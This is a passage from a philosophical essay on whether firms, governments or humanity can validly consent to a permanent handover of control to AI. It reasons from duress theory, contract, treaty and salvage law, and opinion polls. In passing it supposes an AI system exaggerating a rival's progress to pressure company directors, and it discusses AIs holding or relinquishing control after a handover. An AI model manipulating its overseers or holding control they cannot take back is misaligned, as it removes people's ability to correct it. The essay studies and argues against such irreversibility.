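Japa Pallikkathayil argues that a threat spoils consent by damaging the victim's standing towards other people (*The Possibility of Choice*, 2011), not the victim's ability to choose. Victims of threats still act, she told Marshall in *Rethinking the Formula of Humanity*, and we still hold them responsible for what they do, though we may judge them less harshly. But a mugger wrongfully removes the option of keeping both your money and your life. Because you lack an option you are entitled to, handing over your wallet does not give him the right to keep it. Pallikkathayil calls what you have lost "normative authority". For the same reason, a promise the mugger extracted from you would not bind you.

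Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, also uses a pair of cases to argue against a psychological explanation. A customer wants to enter the VIP area of a nightclub that is nearly broke. In the first case, he says he will stop coming if the owner refuses, which would cost the club $1,000. In the second, he says he will spread false rumours, which would also cost it $1,000. The owner lets him in both times, under equally strong pressure, but the consent is valid only in the first case. The difference must be that the customer has a right to stop coming but no right to spread false rumours.

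Dougherty proposes that consent is normally invalid if a person gives it only because somebody has attached a penalty to refusing, and she has a legitimate complaint about how the penalty changes her reasons for refusing. The person who imposes the penalty need not intend to control her. In one of Dougherty's cases, a man has a reputation for smashing the glasses of people who refuse to be pinched. Someone who has heard about him lets him pinch her, and her consent is invalid even though he never made a threat.

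Alder's consent could therefore be invalid even though Birch has demanded nothing. But Alder would also need a legitimate complaint, and when customers leave for a cheaper service, it has no more of one than the nightclub owner who feared a boycott. Pallikkathayil's account gives the same result, because Alder is not entitled to keep its customers whatever Birch charges. Ordinary competition does not invalidate a handover under either theory, even when refusing would mean bankruptcy.

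Dougherty makes an exception for a person who sincerely authorises another to act for her. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Her consent is valid because he cannot stop the bully and does exactly what she would choose for him to do. Now suppose Birch has wronged Alder, and Alder's directors ask Cedar to run their ships. They may sincerely want Cedar to do this, given what Birch has done. But if they could decide how Cedar behaved, they would choose a contract they could cancel, so they have not authorised permanent control unless that is all Cedar can provide.

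### Structural coercion in medical research

Dougherty leaves open whether the way a society is organised can put someone under duress. He suggests asking which parts of her surroundings a person must accept when she consents, and which she may still complain about. Researchers who study clinical trials have argued about a practical version of this question for more than a decade. Fisher (2013), in *Structural Coercion and the Power of Social and Economic Context*, coined the term "structural coercion" for the way social, economic and political conditions compel people to enrol. An American without health insurance may join a drug trial because it is the only way to see a doctor or the best-paid work available, even though the researchers threaten nobody. In a passage that Patricia Kingori quotes in *The ‘empty choice’*, Fisher writes that people may join a study "in order to mitigate the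 threat of structural violence".

Alder is in a similar position because it buys a system from Cedar to protect itself against a danger that Cedar has not threatened it with. Ethics committees that look only for threats and excessive payments by researchers would find nothing wrong in Fisher's case, just as a lawyer who read only the contract between Alder and Cedar would find nothing wrong in Alder's.

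Critics reply that an offer gives a poor person one more option. *Payment in challenge studies*, a paper on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, applies Alan Wertheimer's two tests for coercion and finds that payment meets neither, because it makes the volunteer better off in at least one way and she can still decline. Wilkinson accepts that at least one argument for treating background poverty as coercive has merit, but he points out that it applies equally to dangerous and badly paid construction work. He therefore thinks the case for banning paid surrogacy is weak. If poverty always made consent invalid, poor people could not validly accept jobs or medicine either, so a rule meant to protect them would harm them.

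It is also hard to explain why the pressure must come from a social and unjust source. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), which discusses consent based on preferences shaped by outside pressure, asks why pressure from nature should not count as well. A drought and an unjust land law can leave a farmer equally desperate. One answer is that people can be asked to repeal the law, but having someone to complain to doesn't determine whether the farmer's consent is valid.

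*‘Guidance should have been there 15 years ago’* reports that people involved in medical research in Malawi disagreed about whether treating participants' other illnesses would itself be structural coercion. Some thought it could be, particularly if participants joined to get the care. Others thought it was not, because participants understood the study and volunteered. If free treatment did invalidate consent, a clinic could improve the quality of consent by leaving participants' other illnesses untreated.

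Fisher's idea is more useful as a demand on researchers and governments than as a test of validity. Kingori notes that it does not imply participants lack autonomy or fail to understand the study. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* recommends that researchers pay attention to poverty and to their own power over participants. For example, they could ensure that a woman who joined a trial for treatment gets good care and can leave the trial without losing it. The same demand would require Cedar to make leaving easy.

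The comparison with medicine is too favorable to Cedar in one respect. Researchers who offer a poor man a place in a trial usually did not make him poor, but Cedar may have helped create the pressure on Alder by selling Birch the system that is taking Alder's customers.

### Commercial pressure in the courts

Judges have long refused to cancel a bargain merely because one party had no choice but to accept it. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), a businessman said he had signed a deed under threats to his life. Lord Wilberforce and Lord Simon observed that people in commerce often act under overwhelming pressure, and wrote that "absence of choice in this sense does not negate consent in law" unless the law regards that kind of pressure as illegitimate.

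The Privy Council's *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979) applied a similar idea to a share deal in Hong Kong. The Pao family had agreed to sell a company that owned an unfinished building for shares in Fu Chip, which the Lau brothers controlled. The Paos then refused to complete the sale unless the Laus personally guaranteed the price of 2.52 million of the shares at $2.50 each. The elder brother feared that the public would lose confidence in Fu Chip if the deal collapsed. He took legal advice, decided the risk was small and signed. A year later the shares were worth 36 cents each, and the guarantee obliged the brothers to pay the difference, about $5.4 million.

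The Privy Council enforced the guarantee. It said that commercial pressure alone is not duress, which requires "a coercion of the will". To decide whether someone was coerced, judges should ask whether he protested, had an alternative, took independent advice, and later tried to get out of the contract. Lau had taken a calculated risk that turned out badly. The judges were also reluctant to let courts cancel contracts merely because one side had used a strong position unfairly, since that would make it uncertain which contracts would stand.

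*The Travails of Duress*, an article in a commercial law journal, calls "coercion of the will" a "plausible-sounding but inscrutable expression" that hides the judges' discretion. The criticism resembles Dougherty's point about the nightclub. A person who signs at gunpoint knows what she is doing and wants very much to do it, so it is hard to say in what sense her will is absent.

English judges now ask more directly whether the pressure was legitimate. The UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) concerned a travel agent that sold little except flights to Pakistan, which only one airline operated. During a dispute over unpaid commission, the airline cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement, as it had a contractual right to do in both cases. To avoid going out of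 business, the agent accepted a new contract and gave up its claims to the commission. Nobody disputed that the agent had no reasonable alternative, but the court upheld the contract because the airline's pressure was not illegitimate.

Lord Hodge, for the majority, thought that a threat to do something lawful would rarely count as duress in a commercial negotiation. It might count if a company used reprehensible means to manoeuvre someone into a weak position and then made them give up a legal claim. Lord Burrows proposed a different test, under which such a threat is duress only if the stronger party deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability to its demand, and did not genuinely believe that it was owed what it demanded or had a defence to the claim it wanted dropped. The airline's threat was not duress under this test because the airline honestly believed that it did not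 owe the commission.

Alder would probably lose under either judgment, because its directors have lawyers and Birch has done nothing unlawful. Even if Cedar threatened to switch off its system unless the system could also decide which ships to buy, an English court might treat the threat as just hard bargaining. But judges developed these rules for disputes about money between companies, where leaving a loss with the party that agreed to it makes trade predictable. They had no reason to consider whether a company should be able to give up the power to reverse its own decisions.

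Section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that judges often follow, lets a person cancel a contract if an outsider induced her to agree by an improper threat that left her no reasonable alternative. The section protects innocent parties by barring her from canceling if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and has given something of value or relied materially on the deal.

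If competitors put improper pressure on Alder, Cedar could not easily use this exception. Leaders of the largest laboratories signed the July 2026 statement about competitive pressure. Their signatures do not prove that any threat was improper, but a laboratory that has publicly described the pressure has some reason to look into it before accepting control of a frightened customer.

A victim of duress must also act promptly. In English law, her contract stands until she cancels it, and the Privy Council counted it against Lau that he let the Paos keep believing in the guarantee while the share price fell. A company that hands control to AI may need several years to discover how much it has given up, and by then it may have no route planners left. A right to cancel that lapses unless it is used promptly would therefore give Alder little protection.

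### Treaties signed under threat

International law is stricter about force. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, went to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed a declaration that placed the fate of his people in Hitler's hands. The International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), cited his treatment as an example of coercion against a country's representative. Under article 51 of the convention, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if it was obtained through personal threats against the state's representative. Under article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter.

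Because a treaty imposed by force is void rather than cancellable, a state does not make it binding by tolerating it for years. If the state later wanted to keep the arrangement, the commission wanted it to make a new decision, free from the threat and legally equal to the other side. Applied to a handover, this rule would prevent an AI or its owner from treating people's silence as acceptance. But the rule covers only force, and a peaceful handover by definition involves no force by the AI.

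At the conference that adopted the convention, nineteen states, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. A poor country that depends on one buyer for its only export may be as unable to refuse a treaty as a country with an army on its border. Western governments replied that almost every treaty reflects some inequality of power, and that states would use the wider definition to escape obligations they had come to dislike. The nineteen states did not press their amendment to a vote. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion, and left article 52 unchanged.

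This compromise would matter if governments made treaties about handing control to AI. Suppose a small country agrees to let an AI system run its central bank because a larger one threatens to stop selling it computer chips. Under the narrow reading of article 52, the treaty is valid. If the larger country had threatened to invade instead, the treaty would be void, even if the small country would have suffered less from the invasion than from losing the chips.

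### Rescue at sea

Salvage law is closer to the case of a handover, because it can protect a person in danger even when nobody has threatened her. In 1903 an English court heard a case about the *Port Caledonia*, a sailing ship that had been in danger of colliding with another. A tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

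Article 7 of the 1989 Salvage Convention contains a similar rule. A court may annul or change a salvage contract if the parties made it under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the service. This applies even if the salvor did not cause the danger. But a court cannot annul a contract just because the parties made it in danger. Almost every salvage contract involves danger, and salvors would have little reason to send out a tug if owners could refuse to pay once the ship was safe.

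Salvage law therefore treats a desperate captain's permission for strangers to board and tow his ship differently from his promise to reward them. The permission stands because he needs the tow, but a court can reduce the reward to a fair amount. His position is similar to that of the patient whose surgeon had poisoned her, except that the tug's master did nothing to cause the danger.

Moral theories can explain part of this. Millum compares a man who takes advantage of another person's threat with someone who refuses to pull a drowning man from the water unless he signs away all his property. Both turn a failure of duty into a threat. But a ship's master has a legal duty to save people at sea and no general duty to save property, so the owner of an empty ship has no right to a tow. A court may still reduce the price he promised for one. Courts can thus correct a bargain under salvage law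 even when the stronger party neither caused the danger nor had a duty to end it.

If Alder is like a ship in danger, Cedar is entitled to a fair fee for keeping it in business. Permanent control of the company looks more like taking the ship as payment for the tow. A court that followed the salvage rule could uphold the contract that lets Cedar's system set prices and choose routes, but strike out the clause that stops the directors from ever taking those decisions back.

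Someone who favours a handover might answer that it is sometimes useful because it is permanent. Two hostile governments might trust an AI to control their missiles only if neither could recall it, since either could otherwise take back its missiles and strike first. The strongest reply is that the governments should look for a less permanent arrangement, such as a recall that requires both of them to agree. If no such arrangement would work, giving up the power to recall the AI might be worth it to avoid a war. But the argument covers only the powers the AI needs to keep the peace, which do not include control over schools or elections.

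### The AI, its developer and its owner

We have to identify the recipient of control before we can ask whether the recipient created or exploited the pressure, whether the terms are fair, and whether ignoring the consent would hurt the person who gave it. The phrase "handing control to AI" leaves the recipient unclear. Cedar's system may make Alder's decisions, but Cedar may be able to retrain the system, and Alder's shareholders may own the copy that runs their ships. The system, Cedar and the shareholders could each claim that the directors had given them control.

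The developer has the weakest claim if it helped to create the race. Suppose that Alder and Birch are in the fear game, and that its payoffs leave out the price of the AI. While both companies keep people in charge, neither would take Cedar's system even for free, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. But Cedar could pay Birch slightly more than 1 to take the system, and Birch would accept if it did not think ahead to Alder's response. Alder would then pay up to 1 for the same system, since handing over control would raise its payoff from 0 to 1. When Birch's contract came up for renewal, Birch would also pay up to 1. Cedar would have made money by moving both companies to an outcome they liked less, although each offer was attractive to the company that received it.

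This is much more like poisoning a patient than finding her already ill. But Lord Burrows's test might not cover it, because Cedar is setting terms for a new service and does not claim that Alder owes it anything. Cedar helped create Alder's need, which is a moral reason to refuse Cedar any power beyond what Alder needs to survive. A laboratory that sold to everyone on the same terms and supported an enforceable limit on the race would have a better claim.

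An AI system that only does the work usually hasn't created the pressure, though it might exploit it, for example by exaggerating to the directors how quickly Birch is gaining on them. If the AI is honest, its conduct gives us no reason to reject their consent. But current law does not treat an AI as a person who can hold contractual rights, so any legal right goes to the people or companies behind it. Whether an AI could hold a moral right to govern depends partly on whether it has interests. Even if it does, having been useful to people in trouble would not be enough to justify keeping control for its own benefit.

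If Alder's shareholders own the AI system and can replace it, they have lost less than if Cedar owns it, and the arrangement may amount to delegation. But their shares give them little protection if nobody at Alder understands the business well enough to vote sensibly. Shareholders who pushed the directors to hand over control for a quick profit cannot fairly claim afterwards that Birch left them no choice.

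Treating Alder's consent as entirely invalid could hurt the company. If courts refused to enforce any contract that a company made out of fear of its rivals, Cedar might sell only to companies that were already safe, and Alder would go bankrupt. Alder needs a valid agreement that lets the system run the ships, just as the patient needs her signature to be valid, but it seldom needs to promise never to take back control. If both companies could cancel, they would also keep a chance of returning to human control together.

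### An excuse without a right

A bank clerk who opens the safe for a robber with a gun has a good excuse, and the bank should not fire her, but the robber still has no right to the money. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question from whether he may keep what he took. Millum notes that the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman draws a similar distinction between claims that the person applying the pressure has done wrong and claims that the person who gives in should be excused.

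The two questions also have different thresholds. Dougherty thinks that duress excuses wrongdoing only if the person could not reasonably have withstood it, but that even a slight illegitimate penalty can invalidate consent. If the robber had threatened only to scratch the clerk's car, she should have kept the safe shut, but he would still have no right to the money. Millum disagrees about weak threats to a person's own property, because he thinks consent remains valid if she could reasonably have resisted. But both would allow that a person who has no excuse for handing something over may still give the recipient no right to it.

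A contract can also be valid when the directors had no excuse for signing it. If Alder's directors handed over control out of laziness when the company was in no danger, Cedar's contract might still be valid, and the shareholders would have good reason to dismiss the board. Where competition is fierce but fair, the directors may have an excuse for signing and still be bound by the contract.

Someone with an excuse may also still owe something to other people. Dougherty imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a man unless he kicks a bystander. The man is justified in kicking, but he still owes the bystander an apology and, if possible, compensation, because he is not entitled to make someone else bear the harm of his escape. A laboratory that let AI direct its research for fear of a reckless competitor would have similar obligations to anyone the research injured.

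According to *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai 2019), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin agrees that a promise made under duress gives the coercer no right to have it kept, but she thinks it can still change what the victim ought to do if the victim proposed it herself. If Alder's directors had drafted the contract and offered it to Cedar, they might owe Cedar some warning before switching its system off, even if Cedar had no right to make them keep it running.

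People who defend a handover by saying that nobody could have refused are therefore offering an excuse for the leaders who sign. To establish that the AI, its developer or its owner may keep control, they would have to show how the recipient behaved, what terms it asked for, and that the control belonged to the signers. Alder's directors can give Cedar power over Alder's ships, but not over anybody else's.

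## Whether many separate handovers add up to humanity's consent

Suppose that Alder's directors validly give an AI system permanent control of their ships, and that every other company does the same with its own business. Finance ministries let AI set taxes, courts let it decide most cases, and armies let it plan their wars, and each of these handovers is valid too. AI now directs most of what people used to direct, and somebody says that humanity chose this.

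Many separate agreements to hand control to AI do not show that humanity consented. Each signer agreed to one transfer, not to all of them together. Most living people, and everyone born later, had no part in the decisions. The boards and cabinets that signed may also have given away powers that did not belong to them.

### Agreeing to a part and agreeing to the whole

When Alder's board signs control over to an AI, people still run the ports and the courts, so a judge can put it right if the AI cheats a customer. The judge lets AI decide small claims because she expects company directors to complain if the rulings become strange. The port authority relies on both the judge and the directors. Each gives up its own control because it expects the others to keep theirs. Once all of them have signed, each has what its contract described, but none has the protection it was counting on from the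 others.

A libertarian could reply that if each handover is valid, the total needs no separate consent. If a hundred shopkeepers separately sell their shops to one buyer, he owns the whole high street, even if none of them meant him to. Nozick held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, so a series of valid transfers to AI would be valid as a whole.

The reply works for ordinary shops, because owning a hundred of them gives the owner no power beyond what comes with each one. But if these are the only shops in a remote town, their new owner can also decide who eats, a power no single shopkeeper had to sell. Nozick held that nobody may take over all the drinkable water in a desert, and that owners may not bring about the same result by selling their wells one at a time to the same person. His test was whether the combined holding leaves other people worse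 off than they would be without such ownership. A kind AI might pass, since the test concerns how well people fare and not whether they have a say. But even this theory, the most favourable to separate transfers, requires someone to examine their combined result as well as each transfer.

The boards could also foresee the combined result, at least by the time the fiftieth company signed, but a person can foresee a result without agreeing to it. A commuter who drives to work knows she is helping to cause a traffic jam, yet she may vote for a toll that would end it. In the fear and temptation games, both boards can foresee that both companies will hand over control, and both would prefer that neither did.

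### Whether humanity can act as one

Humanity could choose a handover if every person agreed to it. Otherwise, people would need a way of deciding together that binds those who disagree. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain that for a group to be an agent, its members must organise it so that it has goals and beliefs of its own, acts on them, and corrects them when they conflict. A company or a court can do this, but the passengers on a bus cannot, even if they are all going to the same place.

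Adding up the members' opinions is not enough. Suppose three governments vote on whether to hand control to a particular AI.

| | Is this AI wiser than people? | Should whoever is wiser be in control? | Should this AI be in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second government | Yes | No | No |
| Third government | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a handover and rejects the handover itself. If the three governments vote on the reasons, they hand over control, and if they vote on the conclusion, they keep it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only people's opinions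 on that question. A group that wants to act sensibly therefore has to look at its answers together and revise some of them.

The example is relevant to the argument by some Anthropic employees that people should give up control of whatever AI demonstrably does better. Most people might agree that AI does a job better, and most might agree that whoever does a job better should generally be in charge, yet most might still refuse to put AI in charge. Companies that delegate one task at a time never reach a point where someone would notice this conflict.

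Rousseau also distinguished a people from a crowd. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that if one man enslaved scattered individuals one after another, the result would be "an aggregation, but not an association", however many there were. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had claimed that a people can give itself to a king. Rousseau replied that it must already be a people before it can make the gift, so we should first ask how it became one. By the same reasoning, millions of separate contracts with AI developers would not turn the customers into a people. If Sutton is right that no organisation gives humanity a single point of view, then humanity has not chosen succession, even if many individuals have.

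This standard is strict, but governments have come close to meeting it, which suggests that humanity could make a collective choice, including the choice to keep control. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Each government knew what they were all trying to achieve, and each can withdraw. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so even this agreement was not free of pressure. A treaty about handing control to AI could be a decision by humanity in roughly the same sense.

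### People who decided nothing

Someone who thinks the signatures are enough could say that everyone else consents tacitly, by using AI, living comfortably under it and not rebelling. Philosophers once argued in the same way that people accept a king's rule by staying in his country. David Hume answered in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the argument to saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

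Hume's labourer might have saved enough to leave his country, but if every country had handed control to AI, people would have nowhere to go to escape it. Buying from AI-run companies does not mean accepting AI rule either. A customer who ships her furniture with Birch because it is cheaper is choosing the lower price, and she may not know whether a person or an AI runs the company.

Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. Similarly, if one city put an AI in charge while its neighbours kept human governments, there would be good reason to say that people who moved there knowing this had chosen it. Their choice would not show whether people who stayed away consented to AI control.

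Hume also doubted that the revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced one king with another, was the choice of the nation, as its supporters claimed. He pointed out that a majority of seven hundred men had decided for nearly ten million people. Most of the ten million may have been content, he wrote, but nobody had left the matter to them. The same proportion of today's eight billion people would be 560,000. If handover spread through every firm and ministry, more people than that might take part, each deciding a small piece. If two or three laboratories handed their research to AI and the rest of the world had to live with the result, a few dozen people might make the decision.

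People not yet born are in a weaker position still. Hume remarked that the theory of an original contract supposes that fathers can bind their children and even their most distant descendants. Rousseau denied that they can, because even if a man could give himself away, his children's liberty belongs to them. He concluded that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, in which case it would no longer be arbitrary.

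The absence of consent from future people cannot by itself rule out a handover, because that objection, taken strictly, would condemn every government. Nobody alive voted for the United States Constitution, for example. Hume explained that if human generations replaced one another all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own government. But someone dies and someone is born every hour, so newcomers have to accept most of what they find if there is to be any stability.

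Whether those newcomers can change what they inherit matters more. Americans have amended their constitution twenty-seven times, including once to abolish slavery. People born after a permanent handover would inherit an arrangement they could not change, even together.

### What boards and cabinets may give away

Alder carries food to an island. The islanders depend on its ships, but on Nozick's view this gives them no vote on how Alder runs its business. Even if that is right, the islanders have a power of their own. Through their government, they can require a winter ferry, tax the company or invite another one in. If AI-run shipping becomes so complicated or so powerful that no government can regulate it, the islanders lose this power, which never belonged to Alder.

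Their government cannot simply hand it over for them either. Rousseau, in *Of the Social Contract Part 2*, calls government "simply and solely a commission", which the people can limit, change or take back at will. John Locke had argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that legislators may not hand their lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only lent it to them.

Germany's constitutional court applied a rule of this kind in its 2009 ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty. It allowed parliament to transfer many powers to the Union, which Germany can leave. But it held that parliament may not dissolve Germany's sovereignty into a European federal state, because that step would be irrevocable and only the German people could authorize it, by a direct decision. By the same reasoning, a cabinet could let AI administer pensions but could not permanently give it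 the power to govern.

A referendum would give voters a direct say, but a majority would still be deciding for a minority. Rousseau asked how a hundred people who want a master could have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answered that majority voting is legitimate only if everyone has agreed to it at least once. Few modern democrats require that. They generally think people who lose an election should accept the result, partly because the losers can try again in a few years, but that reason would not apply to a referendum on permanent handover. A national referendum also could not establish the consent of foreigners, who would be nearly everyone affected if the AI ran the world economy.

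### Why permanence raises the standard

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally let people run their own lives out of respect for their liberty, and because a person's choice is evidence that he can at least bear what he has chosen. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices in a single act, and Mill wrote that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Respect for the man's liberty is therefore no reason to hold him to the contract.

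People could hand control to a kind AI without becoming slaves. They might still choose their own work, religion and friends, and lose only their share in directing the future. Rousseau's argument fits this case better because it concerns a whole people. In the chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, he writes that a people can say it wants what a ruler wants today, but it cannot promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. If it "promises simply to obey", he argues, it stops being a people. Alexander's proposal to stop giving directions to a fully aligned AI comes close to such a promise.

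Some permanent commitments are sensible. For example, Germany's constitution puts several principles beyond amendment, including democracy, which protects people's power to decide later. A permanent handover to AI would remove that power.

People also need to be surer that a handover is good if it is permanent. Suppose a good handover would bring a benefit of 1 a year for fifty years, while a bad one would do harm of 4 a year over the same period. Let p be the probability that the handover is good. If nobody can reverse it, its expected value is 50p − 200(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 80 per cent. Now suppose people would notice a mistake after one year and could undo it, but undoing it would do harm of 21. A bad handover would then do harm of 25 in total, and the expected value would be positive if p were above one third. If people took ten years to notice, p would have to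 be above 55 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers like them, evidence that justifies a reversible trial can fall far short of justifying a permanent transfer.

The value of consent also depends on whether the arrangement is permanent. Rousseau allowed that a people's silence counts as consent to its rulers' commands, as long as it is free to oppose them. People who could end an arrangement next month, and don't, are in a sense still choosing it, so a decision that a few people made in a hurry can gain wider consent later. A permanent handover depends entirely on the consent that people gave at the beginning. If they were ill-informed, under pressure or few in number, nothing that happens afterwards can make up for it.

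Refusing can also be irreversible. If an AI-run health service would have cured a disease ten years sooner, a later change of mind cannot save the people who died of it in the meantime. This is a serious reason to delegate medical research to AI quickly, but a much weaker reason to give up the power to revise the delegation, since patients would get the cure whether or not people kept that power.

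### What taking control back would require

The LessWrong post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives several reasons AIs might return control to people. They might decide that the handover was a mistake, for instance because it lacked broad agreement. They might have taken control only for a limited purpose, such as dealing with a rogue AI, and achieved it. They might need greater abilities to go further but be unable to make themselves trustworthy with those abilities. Or they might discover that they were misaligned and be honest enough to step down. According to the post, a return is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions.

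In all of these cases, though, the AIs decide whether to give control back. A king who may abdicate has not given his subjects the power to remove him. If the AIs are as good as the post hopes, being unable to take back control may have little effect on how people live, but it matters a great deal to whether they are still consenting.

The post predicts that people will be busy after a handover, advising the AIs and telling them about human values. A commenter objected that advising is not the same as doing the work. People learn to judge difficult decisions by making similar ones, and the expensive decisions they learn from are the ones AI will take over first. Their reviews may still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the job. An AI that performs well makes this worse, because nothing goes wrong to expose the loss. The commenter concluded that people must actively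 maintain their skills when they seem to need them least, but considered how to do so an open question.

Regular practice without AI is a partial answer. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because reliance on autopilots was weakening their skills. Alder could likewise have people run ten of its ships without AI for a month every year. Its directors would learn what their staff could still do and how much returning fully to human operation would cost. They would also need information about the AI's performance that did not come from the AI, and some assurance that Cedar and its system would obey an order to stop.

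Even with all this in place, Alder might be unable to use it. If Alder takes control back alone, it will lose its customers to Birch and have to pay for the change. Its contract with Cedar may allow it to cancel at a month's notice, but the directors will never do so while Birch stays as it is. They are like Hume's passenger, whom nobody prevents from jumping. Competition also threatens the annual exercise, because Birch could save money by skipping it. A real power to take control back would have to let the rivals do so together and require all of them to stay in practice.

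### What people say they want

The closest thing to a poll on handover comes from Blue Rose Research, which asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures in which the technology works and that AI laboratories regard as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

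Other surveys asked about building or controlling such AI, not about who should rule. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. In that poll, 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from the same month, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including most Democrats and most Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it "extremely" or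 "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Better performance by AI might not change people's minds. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed this to a lack of trust. Some respondents may also have wanted a person to be answerable for the result, however accurate the AI was.

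Poll answers depend heavily on wording. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority favoured measures to make AI safe over either a ban or leaving companies alone. People who want AI to slow down may say they would push a stop button if the poll gives them no option to slow it.

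No poll result like these could amount to consent. Respondents know that their answers decide nothing, they usually have a minute to think, and they cannot speak for people who were not polled. These surveys covered only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity. Even if 90 per cent of respondents had welcomed AI rule, they would have expressed an opinion without authorising anyone. Polls cannot count as a formal refusal either, and a public that dislikes an idea this year may come to like it.

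Polls can still count against a claim of *tacit* consent. Hume wrote that it is absurd to infer a man's consent from his behaviour if he expressly denies consenting, and that nobody consents tacitly unless he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to build superintelligence. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable, but 67 per cent expected somebody to build it. So many Americans seem to think that this decision does not depend on them.

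In the same survey, international scientific organisations and government regulators ranked highest as the bodies that should decide whether and how to develop such AI, and the companies developing it ranked fourth. Sixty-five per cent of respondents called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The figure was 75 per cent among people who knew most about what AI can already do and 49 per cent among those who knew least, so ignorance does not explain the opposition well.

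### Aristocrats and weavers

A strong reply to all of this is that nobody put industrialisation to a vote, yet hardly anyone now wishes it had not happened. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, compares humanity to the aristocrats of the eighteenth century. They could have tried to hold back the industrial revolution to stay dominant for a few more decades, but they were individuals with different interests, not a single body. Many gained from the new industries, some became industrialists, and over time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's position. Barnett thinks people could likewise benefit individually from AI and come to see it as deserving a share of the future.

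The comparison is accurate about the aristocracy's wealth. The Duke of Bridgewater grew rich from a canal that carried coal from his mines to Manchester, and other landowners profited from railways and growing cities. The comparison is less accurate about how the aristocracy lost power. The House of Lords accepted a wider franchise in 1832 and gave up its veto over legislation in 1911, both times because the king had agreed to create enough new lords to outvote those who resisted. The aristocracy gave up its political dominance collectively and under threat, and few people would call it a free choice if humanity did the same.

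The hand-loom weavers are a harder case for Barnett. Power looms destroyed their trade, and many of them spent the rest of their lives in poverty. Nobody asked for their consent, and when other textile workers smashed machines, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812. Most men and practically all women could not vote at the time. Over two centuries the gains were enormous, and life expectancy in Britain roughly doubled, but those who gained most were mostly not the workers who had lost their livelihoods.

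The weavers' children and grandchildren could fight back. Factories needed workers, so workers could strike. They formed unions and won the vote, and Parliament limited working hours and later cleaned up the air. Industrialisation was irreversible too, because returning Britain to hand-looms would have ruined it, but people kept the power to decide what to do about it. People would have much less of that power after a handover to AI, particularly if gradual disempowerment had already made their work unnecessary.

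Barnett's comparison is most persuasive if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. People who own and command such systems would then resemble aristocrats rather closely, and appealing to humanity's consent would be like saying that peasants needed the aristocrats' permission to stop being ruled by them. Aristocrats had no right to rule other people, so they could not complain of losing that privilege. But Barnett writes of *sharing* control with AIs, and the aristocrats did share it. The lords who lost their veto in 1911 kept their seats and could still delay most laws for two years. A full handover would leave people with less say over their own government than those lords kept over everyone else's.

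## Successionist replies: inevitability, willing acceptance and a later choice

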